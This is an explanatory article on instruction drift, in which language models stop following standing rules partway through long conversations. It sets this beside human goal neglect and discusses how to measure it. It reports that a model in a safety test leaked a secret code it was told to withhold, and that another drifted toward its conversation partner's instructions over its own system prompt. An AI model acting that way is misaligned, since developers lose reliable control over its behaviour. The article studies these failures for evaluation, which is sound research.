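# Detecting when a language model stops following an instruction partway through a task

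## What it means for a model to lose track of an instruction

A standing instruction is one that a user or developer gives once and expects the model to keep following, such as "answer in French" or "never use bullet points". Language models often follow such an instruction early in a conversation and break it later, which researchers call instruction drift. Sometimes this happens because the instruction is no longer in the text that the model can read. In other cases, called constraint neglect, the instruction is still in the model's input and the model can restate it, but the output breaks it. For example, a model may avoid bullet points for several replies and then start using them, yet still quote the ban correctly when asked about its formatting rules. The name echoes goal neglect, the psychologists' term for when people disregard a task rule that they have understood and can still recall.

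*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how often models obeyed a ban on bullet points as a conversation grew longer. In each trial, a model acted as an assistant investigating a failed connection in a web application. Early on, it read a policy file with eight rules, including the ban and a requirement to put the incident number INC-08453 in every response. It then received generic requests to continue investigating, followed by a request for a full written summary. A short program checked the summary against each rule. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of trials when the summary was requested at turn 5, 37% at turn 13, and 20% at turn 25. All of those summaries included the incident number, so the model often followed one rule and broke the other in the same response.

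Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, asked models to repeat the rules, which Gamage did not do. Kruthof used a different task, in which seven models revised a research proposal while the user pressed for more novelty and more components. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a restatement probe, a side question whose answer stays out of the main conversation, to ask for the original constraints. The models restated them almost perfectly, but for four of the seven, more than half of the runs under pressure ended in a proposal that stretched or broke a constraint, according to the main judge model.

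### What the model has in front of it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

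The context window is the text a model can use when it generates a response. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a size of one million tokens for its current Claude models. The window holds the system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's general behaviour), then every message and tool result so far. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) count each message as a turn and each exchange as a round, but most later experiments call the whole exchange a turn. Since the model normally receives the full history again each time it responds, an instruction from turn 1 is still in the window at turn 50.

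An instruction in the model's context is not guaranteed to affect its output, because training only makes the model more likely to follow instructions. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a user's written instructions as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a separate mechanism for blocking an action outright.

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer contains attention heads, and each head brings in information from earlier tokens by taking a weighted average:

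output at position t = Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ, with every αₜⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αₜⱼ = 1

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and αₜⱼ is the weight that the head gives to token j when processing position t. The weights depend on how well the vectors at the two positions match, so a token far back can still receive a large weight. But the weights sum to one, so any weight given to new text is unavailable to the instruction. If a head weighted all tokens equally, a 20-token rule would receive 10% of the total in a 200-token context and 0.1% in a 20,000-token context. Trained heads do not weight tokens equally, so the real share has to be measured.

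A hidden state is the vector at a given layer and position. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state from the layer below, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state at the current position. A rule against bullet points can therefore prevent one only if the rule, or something the model computed from it earlier, reaches the current position and shifts the probabilities there enough.

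### A lost instruction, a lost fact and an ordinary error

Researchers usually test whether a model remembers a fact by asking for it, and the question reminds the model what to look for. A model has to follow a standing instruction without such a reminder. For example, Gamage's request for an incident summary mentioned neither bullet points nor the policy file, but the model still had to follow the rule.

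Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran a small test of recall and compliance on GPT-4o and DeepSeek models. The models remembered twelve facts and rules far better than expected in a conversation of up to 200 turns, each padded with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text. In a separate test, GPT-4o listed five items when the prompt required eight, and wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. Good recall and poor compliance can therefore coexist, but these shortfalls came in a first reply, so they show partial compliance from the outset rather than drift.

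An ordinary error is a failure at the task itself, and ruling it out takes two checks. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) applies both to 187 replies in which a model completed an added task correctly but broke a formatting rule that it had followed in a baseline condition. The correct answer shows that the model had not broken down generally, and the baseline shows that it was able to follow the rule. In 55 of the replies, the model followed the rule for one part and broke it when moving to the next task. In another 44, it produced the required ending and then kept writing. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) measures the opposite case, in which a model follows the instruction but gets the answer wrong. Its instructional accuracy score credits any answer of the right kind, so a model that has to name a capital city would get credit even for naming the wrong one.

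### Five reasons for breaking a rule late in a task

A bullet point at turn 13 has at least five possible explanations. It looks the same under all of them, and they require different evidence.

A model that breaks a rule may never have understood or followed it. Checking whether it complies at the first opportunity, in a short context, settles this. In Gamage's experiment, GPT-4o-mini broke at least one of the eight rules in every trial at turn 5 and at every later depth, so its rate of full compliance was already zero and could not fall as the conversation grew longer. Where compliance is poor from the start, asking the model which of two sample replies obeys the rule would help distinguish misunderstanding from a persistent habit.

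The rule may also no longer be in the context. Anthropic notes that some chat interfaces discard the oldest messages as the context window fills. Agent software may also replace old messages with a summary that omits the rule (context compaction). This can happen in experiments too. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models over 50-turn conversations and used a sliding window whenever the history outgrew a model's context, so some late violations may involve a rule that was no longer in the model's input. Reading the exact input that the model received shows whether the rule was still there.

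The model may also barely attend to a rule that is still in its context. In that case, the attention heads should put little weight on the rule's tokens, and deleting the rule from the input should hardly change the next-token probabilities. A restatement probe cannot exclude this explanation, because the question directs the model to the rule. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT a system prompt that demanded English and a later request for French. Compliance fell from 61.7% when one exchange separated the two to zero when eight did. In separate checks, the model identified both the conflicting request and the non-compliant reply almost perfectly. A focused question evidently makes the model use the rule again, but that reveals little about how the rule affected the reply while the model was writing it.

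The rule may also reach the point where the model chooses its next token but be outweighed by other influences. For example, a model's habit of writing incident summaries in bullets, or the bullets in its earlier replies, may raise the probability of another bullet more than the rule lowers it. If so, a classifier trained on hidden states should be able to detect the rule when the model violates it, and deleting the rule should make bullets even more likely. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found this type of failure in the N-back task, where the model must judge whether the current letter matches the one N positions earlier. On most of the matches that the models missed, the relevant attention heads did attend to the right letter. Sharpening attention brought negligible gains, whereas suppressing information about the identity of the other letters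 helped in nearly all conditions. This result shows that transformers can fail in this way, but remembering letters is very different from following a rule, so it does not show how often this failure occurs when models stop following instructions.

The last explanation is that the rule conflicts with another instruction and the model follows the other one. This can be correct, for instance when users withdraw their own earlier request. Developers therefore rank the sources of instructions, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. If the model complies again once the competing instruction is removed, the conflict was the likely cause. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) make this comparison by dividing performance on a task under conflict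 by performance on the same task without it. A ratio well below one indicates that the conflict caused the failure. If the rule had only lost influence as the context grew longer, the model would break it in both conditions and the ratio would stay near one.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kariyappa and Suh used these traces to sort violations into three types. The model may omit the rule from its trace, mention the rule but rank it wrongly against a conflicting request, or reach the right decision and then break the rule in its reply. With formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures were mostly wrong rankings when the conflicting request came immediately. As harmless exchanges separated the two instructions, omissions made up a growing share of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on safety rules, mostly reached the right decision and then violated it. In one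 safety test, the trace included a reminder that the response must not contain a secret code, but the response included the code in a pseudocode version of the system prompt. Kariyappa and Suh treat traces as diagnostic evidence, not as an infallible record of the computation, but the results make it unlikely that all late violations have a single cause.

### Occasions and the compliance curve

Most of these tests require knowing when the rule stopped working. A score for the finished task doesn't show this, because a failed run could have broken the rule at step 2 or at step 19. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) show how much the timing can vary in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and end the episode. From 84,540 runs, they computed the hazard, which is the probability of taking the smaller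 reward at a given step among runs that had waited until then. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, others took the smaller reward mostly at the start, and a few had two peaks. The rules allowed an agent to take the smaller reward at any time, so the test measured persistence more than obedience. Because the first lapse ended the episode, the test also could not show whether the agent would have gone back to waiting.

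Counting violations by position is not enough to show that a model has lost track of an instruction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that in real coding conversations of more than four turns, non-compliance tends to occur in the last fifth of the conversation. But later turns may contain more instructions to break, and users may give up soon after a failure, which would put the failure near the end.

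The missing denominator is the number of occasions, which are points in the output where the instruction affects what the model should write or do. For a ban on bullet points, a long incident summary offers several occasions and a one-word answer offers none. Li and colleagues created occasions at regular intervals. For each round of a finished conversation, they replaced the user's message with a fixed test question and had the model answer again. Canaverde and colleagues discarded constraints that models usually satisfied without being told, since complying with those isn't evidence of following an instruction. The compliance curve shows, for each step, the number of runs that followed the instruction divided by the number that had an occasion to.

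Take a ten-step task with one occasion per step, and write 1 where the model keeps the rule and 0 where it breaks it.

| Pattern | Steps 1 to 10 | Overall | Steps 1–5 | Steps 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gradual decline | 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Random lapses | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

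The overall score is 60% in every row. Grading only the last step would pass the run with random lapses and fail the other two. The rows differ only in the order of the ones and zeros, and the order in a single run can be misleading. Six successes can fall among ten steps in 210 ways, and only one of those is the clean break in the top row. In 55 of the 210, about 26%, four or more successes fall in the first half, so distinguishing a gradual decline from chance takes many runs.

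Averaging over many runs can make sudden failures look like a gradual decline. Suppose that ten runs keep the rule for one step, two steps, three steps and so on up to ten, and that no run keeps the rule again after breaking it. Average compliance falls steadily from 100% at step 1 to 10% at step 10, although each failure was sudden. The curve would be the same if every run's chance of compliance fell by ten percentage points a step. The two cases differ in what happens after a violation. Among runs that broke the rule at step 5, about half would keep it at step 6 if the decline were gradual and the steps independent, and none would if the loss were permanent. The fall from 73% to 20% that Gamage reports is consistent with either case, because the figures for different depths come from separate conversations.

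Grading errors can look like random lapses. The judge model that Canaverde and colleagues chose wrongly rejected 11.5% of replies written to satisfy a constraint, so a ten-step run with no real violations would show about one on average. Their results are still informative because they scored every turn and included conversations in which the user replaces one constraint with another. Average accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement and then declined again, often more steeply. A general loss of ability in long conversations cannot explain the whole decline, because accuracy recovered even as the conversation grew longer.

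## Goal neglect in people: the experiments and what they measured

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how people can state a rule yet fail to follow it. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal lobe damage to raise a hand when a light came on. A patient might say that he had to raise his hand, yet make no attempt to do it. In *The central executive component of working memory*, Baddeley and Duncan describe a patient who was given scissors and string and asked not to cut yet. He started cutting, and continued while agreeing that he was not supposed to.

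Episodes like these were too unpredictable for experiments, so John Duncan and his colleagues in Cambridge designed a task that would produce them regularly. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) called what they saw goal neglect. It was extremely common after frontal damage, but some healthy people showed it too. It tended to happen when the task was new, people got little feedback about their errors, and they had to meet several requirements at once.

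### The letter-monitoring task

Participants watch pairs of characters flash up in the middle of a screen. They read aloud the letters on one side only and ignore any digits. A message at the start of each trial, WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT, gives the side. Near the end, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left, whichever side they have been watching so far.

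Here is an invented trial in Baddeley and Duncan's format, with a plus as the late cue:

WATCH LEFT | G T | 5 8 | 3 1 | K P | M C | 6 2 | 7 7 | S B | 1 4 | H Z | + | 2 6 | L X | A J

A correct report is G, K, M, S, H and then X, J. Someone who ignores the plus sign ends with L, A instead. The opening message lasts one second. The cue and each pair are shown for 200 milliseconds, with a 200-millisecond gap after each, so the whole stream takes less than six seconds.

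The late cue matters on only half of the trials. After WATCH RIGHT, a person who ignores a plus still reads the correct letters, so the rule is needed only on trials that require a switch. Baddeley and Duncan therefore scored trials in sets of four, two "stay" and two "switch". A participant passed a set by getting at least one of each kind right.

The experimenters also made sure that participants knew the rule. After a practice trial, they asked each participant what to do for a plus and for a minus, and they repeated the rule and the practice until the answer was correct. Two pieces of paper stayed on the table throughout, one marked MINUS on the participant's left and one marked PLUS on the right.

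The first group was 90 adults aged 29 to 47. The table covers their first 24 trials, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Trials | People who had not yet passed a set | People who now passed for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 90 | 60 |
| 5–8 | 30 | 14 |
| 9–12 | 16 | 1 |
| 13–16 | 15 | 6 |
| 17–20 | 9 | 1 |
| 21–24 | 8 | 0 |

All 15 people who failed the first three sets ignored the plus or minus sign, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started. Between trials 12 and 13, the experimenters asked everyone to repeat the rule, and everyone did so correctly. Six of the 15 then began to follow it. After each later trial, half of the participants also had to say which sign they had seen and which side they had watched. That half improved more, but some people who had only repeated the rule also improved.

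Seven of the 15 recovered during the second block of 12 trials and did the rest of the task correctly, so the task had not been too fast or too hard for them. A later experiment with 41 people aged 60 to 70 gave stronger evidence of this. In the third block, the experimenter pointed out every mistake with the sign, and by the end of the block everyone who had been failing was succeeding. Five of seven patients with brain damage mostly in the frontal lobes failed the first block, compared with only one in six of the 90 healthy adults, though the patient group was small.

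People who neglected the sign did so from the first trial, and those who had followed it once very rarely failed afterwards. This time course is quite different from that of instruction drift. The task is therefore useful for separating knowledge from behaviour, but it is little help in explaining why someone would follow a rule for a while and then stop.

Failure also depended on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Baddeley and Duncan measured it with the Culture Fair test, a set of puzzles made of shapes. Neglect was almost certain in people who scored more than one standard deviation below the population average and absent in those who scored more than one above it, although few people fell at either extreme. In the older group, neglect correlated .54 with errors on the puzzles but only .05 with vocabulary, a difference that a general difficulty with verbal instructions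 would not produce.

### Rules that nobody needs

In 2008, Duncan and colleagues asked whether neglect depends on how much people have to do at a given moment or on how much the instructions contain. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes one of the experiments. Participants saw two digits with coloured shapes around them. They pressed a key on the side of the larger digit if the shapes matched in colour or in form, but not both, and otherwise did nothing.

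One group had also learned and practised a second task, adding up digits that appeared without shapes. The experimenters told this group that no such digits would appear in the main experiment, and none did. Both groups therefore faced the same kinds of trial, yet the group with the extra instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule. A typical error was to treat a double match as a single match throughout. People often described the neglected rule correctly afterwards.

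*Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed* (Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the letter-monitoring task that gave a similar result. The task had one part with letters and another with numbers. Some participants received the instructions for both parts at the start, and others received each set just before they needed it. Those who received all the instructions at the start ignored the late cue more often.

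The order of the instructions may also matter. Baddeley and Duncan had 38 adults do the letter task while pressing a key whenever a dot appeared. In the first block, people who heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.17 responses to the early dot, compared with 6.61 for those who heard about them second. All of them could describe the dot rule afterwards. But order made no difference to neglect of the plus and minus signs, and Baddeley and Duncan wanted a replication because the groups were small.

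### Scoring ten rules separately

The letter task tests one vulnerable rule. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) describes a test that scores every rule separately. The 88 participants were aged 19 to 65, and their Culture Fair IQs averaged 103 and ranged from 76 to 139, roughly the range in the general population. Each person did one task with pictures of animals and another with coloured shapes. Both tasks had five rules for responding to different kinds of display.

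Participants first read an overview of the task and then each of the five rules, shown with an example on its own screen for 30 seconds. The experimenters then asked participants how they would respond to each kind of display. If a participant made a mistake, the experimenters corrected it and went through all five rules again, until every answer was right. Participants then did 16 practice trials and 40 scored trials, with each display on the screen for two seconds. At the end, the experimenters asked about each rule once more.

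Average accuracy was 56%. Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if a person got fewer than 25% of its trials right, a cut-off they call arbitrary. By that standard, people neglected 28% of the rules. They neglected the second rule in the instructions most often, at 42%, and the fifth least often, at 19%. This does not fit the idea that people neglect a rule simply because it comes late in the instructions, as seemed to happen with the dots. But the order was the same for everyone, so the second rule may just have been harder to apply.

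With 88 people and ten rules each, there were 880 combinations of person and rule. About 246 of these were cases of neglect, in which the person broke the rule nearly all the time. In 65% of those cases (roughly 160, or about 18% of all combinations), the person still recalled the rule correctly at the end. In the other 86 or so cases, the person may have forgotten the rule or come to misremember it.

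The average score across the ten rules correlated with Culture Fair IQ at .57. The correlation was the same after Duncan and colleagues removed every rule that a person had described wrongly at the end, so forgetting cannot explain it. Four standard memory tests correlated less strongly with IQ, from .35 for remembering words between sums to .45 for repeating a sequence of positions, though the difference between .57 and .45 was not statistically significant.

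This test is weaker than the letter task in one respect, because someone who tried to apply a complicated rule but ran out of time could score below 25% without having disregarded it. Each response had to come within about two seconds, and Duncan and colleagues did not prompt people afterwards to see whether they recovered.

Other laboratories have not always found the link with intelligence. Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, gave the letter task to 66 adults, most of them students. Fluid intelligence correlated only .17 with performance, which was not significant. People who rated themselves as inattentive did worse, even after the analysis controlled for IQ, hyperactivity and impulsivity. Iveson and colleagues also found that fluid intelligence mattered little, however many rules people had to remember.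 Duncan's group often recruited middle-aged and older people to obtain a wide spread of scores, and a narrower spread would weaken the correlation. That could explain the result with students, but it is less convincing for Iveson and colleagues' result, because they tested older adults as well.

### Too many rules, or too many in one place

Duncan and colleagues explained their 2008 results by proposing that people convert instructions into a "task model", a working representation of the rules and facts they need. This model has limited capacity. As it fills up, the rules compete, and some become too weak to control behaviour. The account correctly predicts that unused rules impair performance, since they also take up capacity.

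*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017) provides further support. Before each run, 36 people memorised either two or four rules, each linking a geometric figure to a picture. One figure then appeared, and for the next 29 seconds participants pressed a key whenever its picture came up. Only one rule applied at a time, and everyone recalled all the rules before and after. People still missed more pictures when they had memorised four rules, mainly in the half of the group with lower fluid intelligence. The effect was small, because error rates were only about 1% to 4%. The analysis also excluded the few periods in which people seemed to have missed the figure or searched for the wrong picture, and outright neglect would have shown up in those periods.

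The task-model account does not easily explain why people can still recite a rule that has become too weak to guide their behaviour. It works only if the task model is separate from the memory that people use to answer questions. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* used brain imaging to look for weakened rules directly. The researchers expected harder instructions to leave a fainter trace of each rule in the prefrontal cortex, but they found no such weakening, and the trend ran slightly the other way. They suggest that people may retrieve a rule correctly and then fail to carry it out. This null result is weak evidence against the idea that neglected rules have simply faded.

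Bhandari and Duncan then showed that the total number of rules is not what matters most. Each of their tasks had two sub-tasks, which came up in random order. In one, participants saw two letters under a picture of a motorbike and had to touch the lower-case letter. On a quarter of the trials, a dot appeared beneath that letter, and they had to touch the dot instead. In the complex form of this sub-task, four pictures appeared, and two further rules determined which one to use. The other sub-task had the same structure but used pictures of books. The experimenters could therefore add the same number of rules to either the sub-task they were scoring or the other one.

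Across two experiments with 80 people, accuracy on the exceptional trials was 92.4% when the extra rules belonged to the other sub-task and 82.8% when they belonged to the same one. The total number of rules was the same in both conditions, so a limit on the total cannot explain the gap. The work of applying the extra rules does not explain it either. In some blocks, half of the trials in a complex sub-task showed only one picture, so people did not need the extra rules, and accuracy was about the same on those trials as on the full ones.

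Bhandari and Duncan conclude that people divide a task into chunks and must pick out the rules that apply at each decision. Irrelevant rules make this harder when they belong to the same chunk. The order of the instructions did not seem to create the chunks. The same pattern appeared in a group that heard all the rules for one sub-task and then all the rules for the other, and in a group that heard the rules step by step, switching between sub-tasks.

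Bhandari and Duncan also examined when neglect sets in by plotting, trial by trial, the cases in which accuracy was 50% or lower. At the beginning, people chose the correct response about 40% of the time and their most common wrong response about equally often. Over the first ten or so trials, the wrong response almost completely replaced the correct one. So these participants settled into the error as they practised, rather than starting with a fixed misunderstanding. Because the analysis included only people who ended up doing badly, it does not show how often an inconsistent start leads to lasting neglect.

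Time pressure may still contribute to neglect. Iveson and colleagues found that slower processing predicted more neglect in older adults, and that neglect increased when the characters came faster. But they counted half an error when a person reported no letters after the late cue, so someone who simply could not keep up would have been scored as partly neglectful. Time pressure is not necessary for neglect, because Bhandari and Duncan's participants had up to 20 seconds for each response.

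### Keeping a goal active

Other psychologists explain neglect as a failure to keep a goal active while doing something else. The main evidence comes from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of words such as "red" and "green". Iveson and colleagues summarise a 2003 study by Michael Kane and Randall Engle in which the word and the ink agreed on most trials. Reading the word then usually gives the right answer, so people can lose track of the goal of naming the ink without noticing. The lapse becomes visible on the rare trials where they differ. Ritske De Jong and colleagues argued in 1999 that errors in such tasks have two separate causes, goal neglect and a limited ability to suppress the wrong response.

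In *Inattention and task switching performance*, Arabacı and Parris (2019) distinguish between proactive control, which is holding a goal in mind before it is needed, and reactive control, which is retrieving the goal when it is needed. They asked people to switch between two ways of judging numbers, such as whether a number was odd or even and whether it was higher or lower than five. People who rated themselves as inattentive tended not to prepare for a switch, especially when they could wait and react.

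Brain stimulation offers a more direct test. Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, applied magnetic pulses to a part of the left prefrontal cortex that supports working memory. Each of 26 young adults had 20 minutes of real stimulation on one day and sham stimulation on another. Neglect in the letter task was lower after real stimulation, once the analysis controlled for age and fluid ability. Accuracy on an N-back memory task also rose. These results are consistent with the idea that better working memory helps people hold on to a goal, but a general improvement in performance could also explain them.

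If people lose track of a goal only now and then, they should mostly follow the rule, with scattered lapses. The Stroop errors fit this pattern well, but the letter task errors fit it poorly, because people who neglected the sign usually missed it from the beginning and rarely relapsed after getting it right. Psychologists call both patterns goal neglect, though Bhandari and Duncan acknowledge that it is unclear how closely the two are related.

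### Remembering at the right moment

Prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention later, such as posting a letter on the way home. It can fail in someone who would describe the intention perfectly if asked. If goal neglect is a failure of this kind, a participant in the letter task knows what a plus means, but seeing the plus does not bring the rule to mind in the half-second when it would help. *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes* (Duncan, 1995) similarly tied neglect to new situations and to weak prompts from the environment.

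This explanation easily accounts for why people can recall rules they fail to follow. Bhandari and Duncan point out that a question about the rules may resemble the original instructions more than a trial does, and so be a better reminder. They think that when the rules are complicated, the main difficulty is retrieving them. When a rule is simple, such as watching the side that an arrow indicates, they suspect the difficulty is triggering it at the right time.

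In *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*, Cullen, Brennan and colleagues (2016) gave 18 patients with brain injuries five minutes to play four computer games twice each. Nothing prompted them to change games, although they could press a button to see the time left. The number of games they played correlated at .68 and .57 with two established tests of the same kind, but at only .03 with a test of reasoning. Remembering to switch may therefore be a different ability from handling a complicated set of new rules. However, with only 18 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation with reasoning.

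If the problem is timing, a content-free alert should help. Such an alert, for example a tone, interrupts people without telling them what to do. It cannot restore a forgotten rule, so any improvement means that the person still had the rule and was not using it. Cullen and colleagues report that external alerts and training in managing goals have each changed the behaviour of patients with goal neglect.

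Baddeley and Duncan tried something similar with their older participants. In the second block, half of them saw large arrows pointing at the plus or minus sign, without an explanation or a reminder of the rule. The other half repeated the rule and answered questions after each trial. Across the two halves, the proportion of failing participants who passed the next set of trials rose from 15% to 29%, not a significant increase. Everyone succeeded only after the experimenter began to point out mistakes. They had also had more practice by then, but the result suggests that making a cue more noticeable is not always enough.

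### Capture by an old rule

People also make capture errors, in which a familiar action replaces the one they intended. For example, someone opens a browser to pay a bill and starts answering email instead. Most people who neglected the sign in the letter task kept reading from the side where they had begun, which looks like a capture error caused by the first part of the trial.

Roca, García and colleagues (2018), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, describe four people who had to list words beginning with "p" for a minute and then list animals. Each listed some animals correctly until naming one that began with "p", and then went back to listing "p" words that were not animals. Three had symptoms such as changes in behaviour or rigid thinking, but the fourth was a healthy 70-year-old lawyer.

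Roca and colleagues then tried to produce the effect in 101 healthy people, who repeated lists of digits and letters according to a series of rules. Some lists had the same correct answer under the current rule and the previous one. For example, 2-8-8-2 is the same forwards and backwards. People made more errors on the list that followed one of these, as the researchers had predicted. But the difference from ordinary lists was clear in only one of the three tasks, and people did not always return to the old rule when they made an error. Bringing an old rule to mind seems to cause general interference as well as capture.

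Capture also explains only some of Bhandari and Duncan's results. If capture were the cause, people would treat exceptional trials as ordinary ones, because three-quarters of the trials were ordinary. Only 17 of the 78 cases of very poor performance on exceptional trials followed this pattern. In many of the others, people confused the two kinds of trial or used a response from another sub-task. Some people applied the exception to the ordinary trials, which is the opposite of what habit would produce.

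The evidence is strongest for a failure that occurs as people turn new instructions into behaviour and that gets worse when related rules interfere with one another. This explains why unused rules make performance worse, why the failure starts early and why people recover after feedback. Lapses in well-practised tasks, missed intentions and capture errors probably have partly different causes, even though in each case the person may still be able to state the rule.

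### How to design a test of neglect

The experiments suggest checking that people understand the rules before scoring begins. Duncan's group asked about every rule and repeated the instructions until the answers were correct. It also helps to show that the person can follow the rule, since describing it correctly does not prove this. In the letter task, the experimenters showed this by giving reminders and feedback after the person had failed to follow the rule.

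Experimenters need to test recall again after the task, because people can forget a rule while doing it. Bhandari and Duncan compared each person's errors with the rules they described at the end. In 53 of the 125 cases of very poor performance, a mistaken memory of the rules explained the errors. Without that check, all 125 would have been counted as neglect. In the letter task, several people began to follow the rule after merely repeating it, so the main recall test for people has to come after the scored trials. A restatement probe for a language model avoids this problem because its answer never enters the main conversation.

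Each rule should have its own score, based only on trials where the rule affects the correct response. The average accuracy of 56% in the 2012 experiment does not show that neglect rates ranged from 19% to 42% across rules. In the letter task, a person who always ignores the late cue can still get half of the trials right.

Finally, the number of rules in the instructions should vary independently of the number a person has to apply at a given moment. One way is to give two groups the same trials but teach one group an additional task that never comes up. Another is to teach everyone the complex version and mix in trials that need only the simple one. The extra rules should also sometimes belong to the same part of the task as the rule being scored and sometimes to a different part, because Bhandari and Duncan found that the same number of rules impaired performance far more in one case than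 in the other.

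## Does compliance fall as a conversation grows longer?

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether chatbots keep following a system prompt over eight rounds of conversation. They gave two copies of the same model separate system prompts and had them talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the agent being tested. In one example, the agent had to reply in French while the simulated user had to be very happy. At each round, the researchers replaced the simulated user's message with a test question about visiting London, and a language detector scored the agent's answer between 0 and 1. The 100 system prompts also included characters to play, answer formats and facts to remember, and each prompt had its own scoring program.

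Across 200 conversations with randomly paired system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. The model never saw its partner's instruction, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the partner's messages. It also drifted when the partner had no system prompt, so the drift did not require a competing instruction.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model paid less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grew. But each round also added a reply from the agent, and a reply that broke the instruction could serve as an example for the next one. Their test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of these examples.

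### Twelve models and eight rules

Gamage tested 12 newer models over longer conversations, in 4,416 trials. The policy file contained eight rules. Three required the model to start every response with "STATUS:", end it with an AUDIT-OK tag, and include the incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The request for a full summary came at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25.

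Gamage ran the trials in three conditions. The plain condition added no text to the conversation. The tool condition gave the model descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens. The padding condition, which Gamage ran on only two models, used neutral, similarly structured descriptions of monitoring tools. Each combination of model, condition and depth usually had 30 trials.

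Results for individual rules are available for four models. The table shows the percentage of summaries without bullet points in the plain condition.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
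| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each figure comes from 30 trials, so a difference of ten points could easily be chance, but the declines for Mistral and Qwen are too large and steady to be chance. Nemotron's compliance fell early and then partly recovered. Gemma never used a bullet point in the plain condition, and did so only twice in 185 trials with the extra tools.

Mistral's summaries in the plain condition always included the "STATUS:" header and the incident number. Gamage concludes that bans decay while requirements persist, but the results for the other rules don't all fit this pattern. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%, but it followed the bans on the first person and "however" at least 90% of the time at every depth. Qwen followed four of the five bans at least 90% of the time, but at every depth it ended fewer than half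 of its summaries with the required AUDIT-OK tag.

Compliance may therefore depend more on what a rule forbids than on whether it is a ban. Technical summaries often contain bullet points and code blocks, whereas the word "however" is easy to leave out. Gamage labels the bullet ban and the incident number as equally hard, but copying a fixed string into a summary is arguably much easier than writing the whole summary without bullets. Running the same task without the rules would have shown how often the model used each forbidden item by default.

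For the other eight models, Gamage reports only how often a summary broke at least one rule. Declines in compliance were common among these models but varied widely in size. In the plain condition, the rate of summaries with a broken rule rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku, and only from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1's rate showed no clear trend. It was 10% at turn 5, 33% at turn 20 and 3% at turn 25.

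### Is length itself the cause?

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, meaning that the policy file gets a smaller share of attention as other text accumulates. But the experiment did not measure attention, and its results only partly fit this explanation.

In a regression on 4,004 trials, violations became more likely as the number of tokens rose. The number of turns had no detectable effect after controlling for token count (p = 0.78). This seems to support dilution, but the tool condition added both tokens and technical content, so the regression cannot show which of the two caused the increase in violations.

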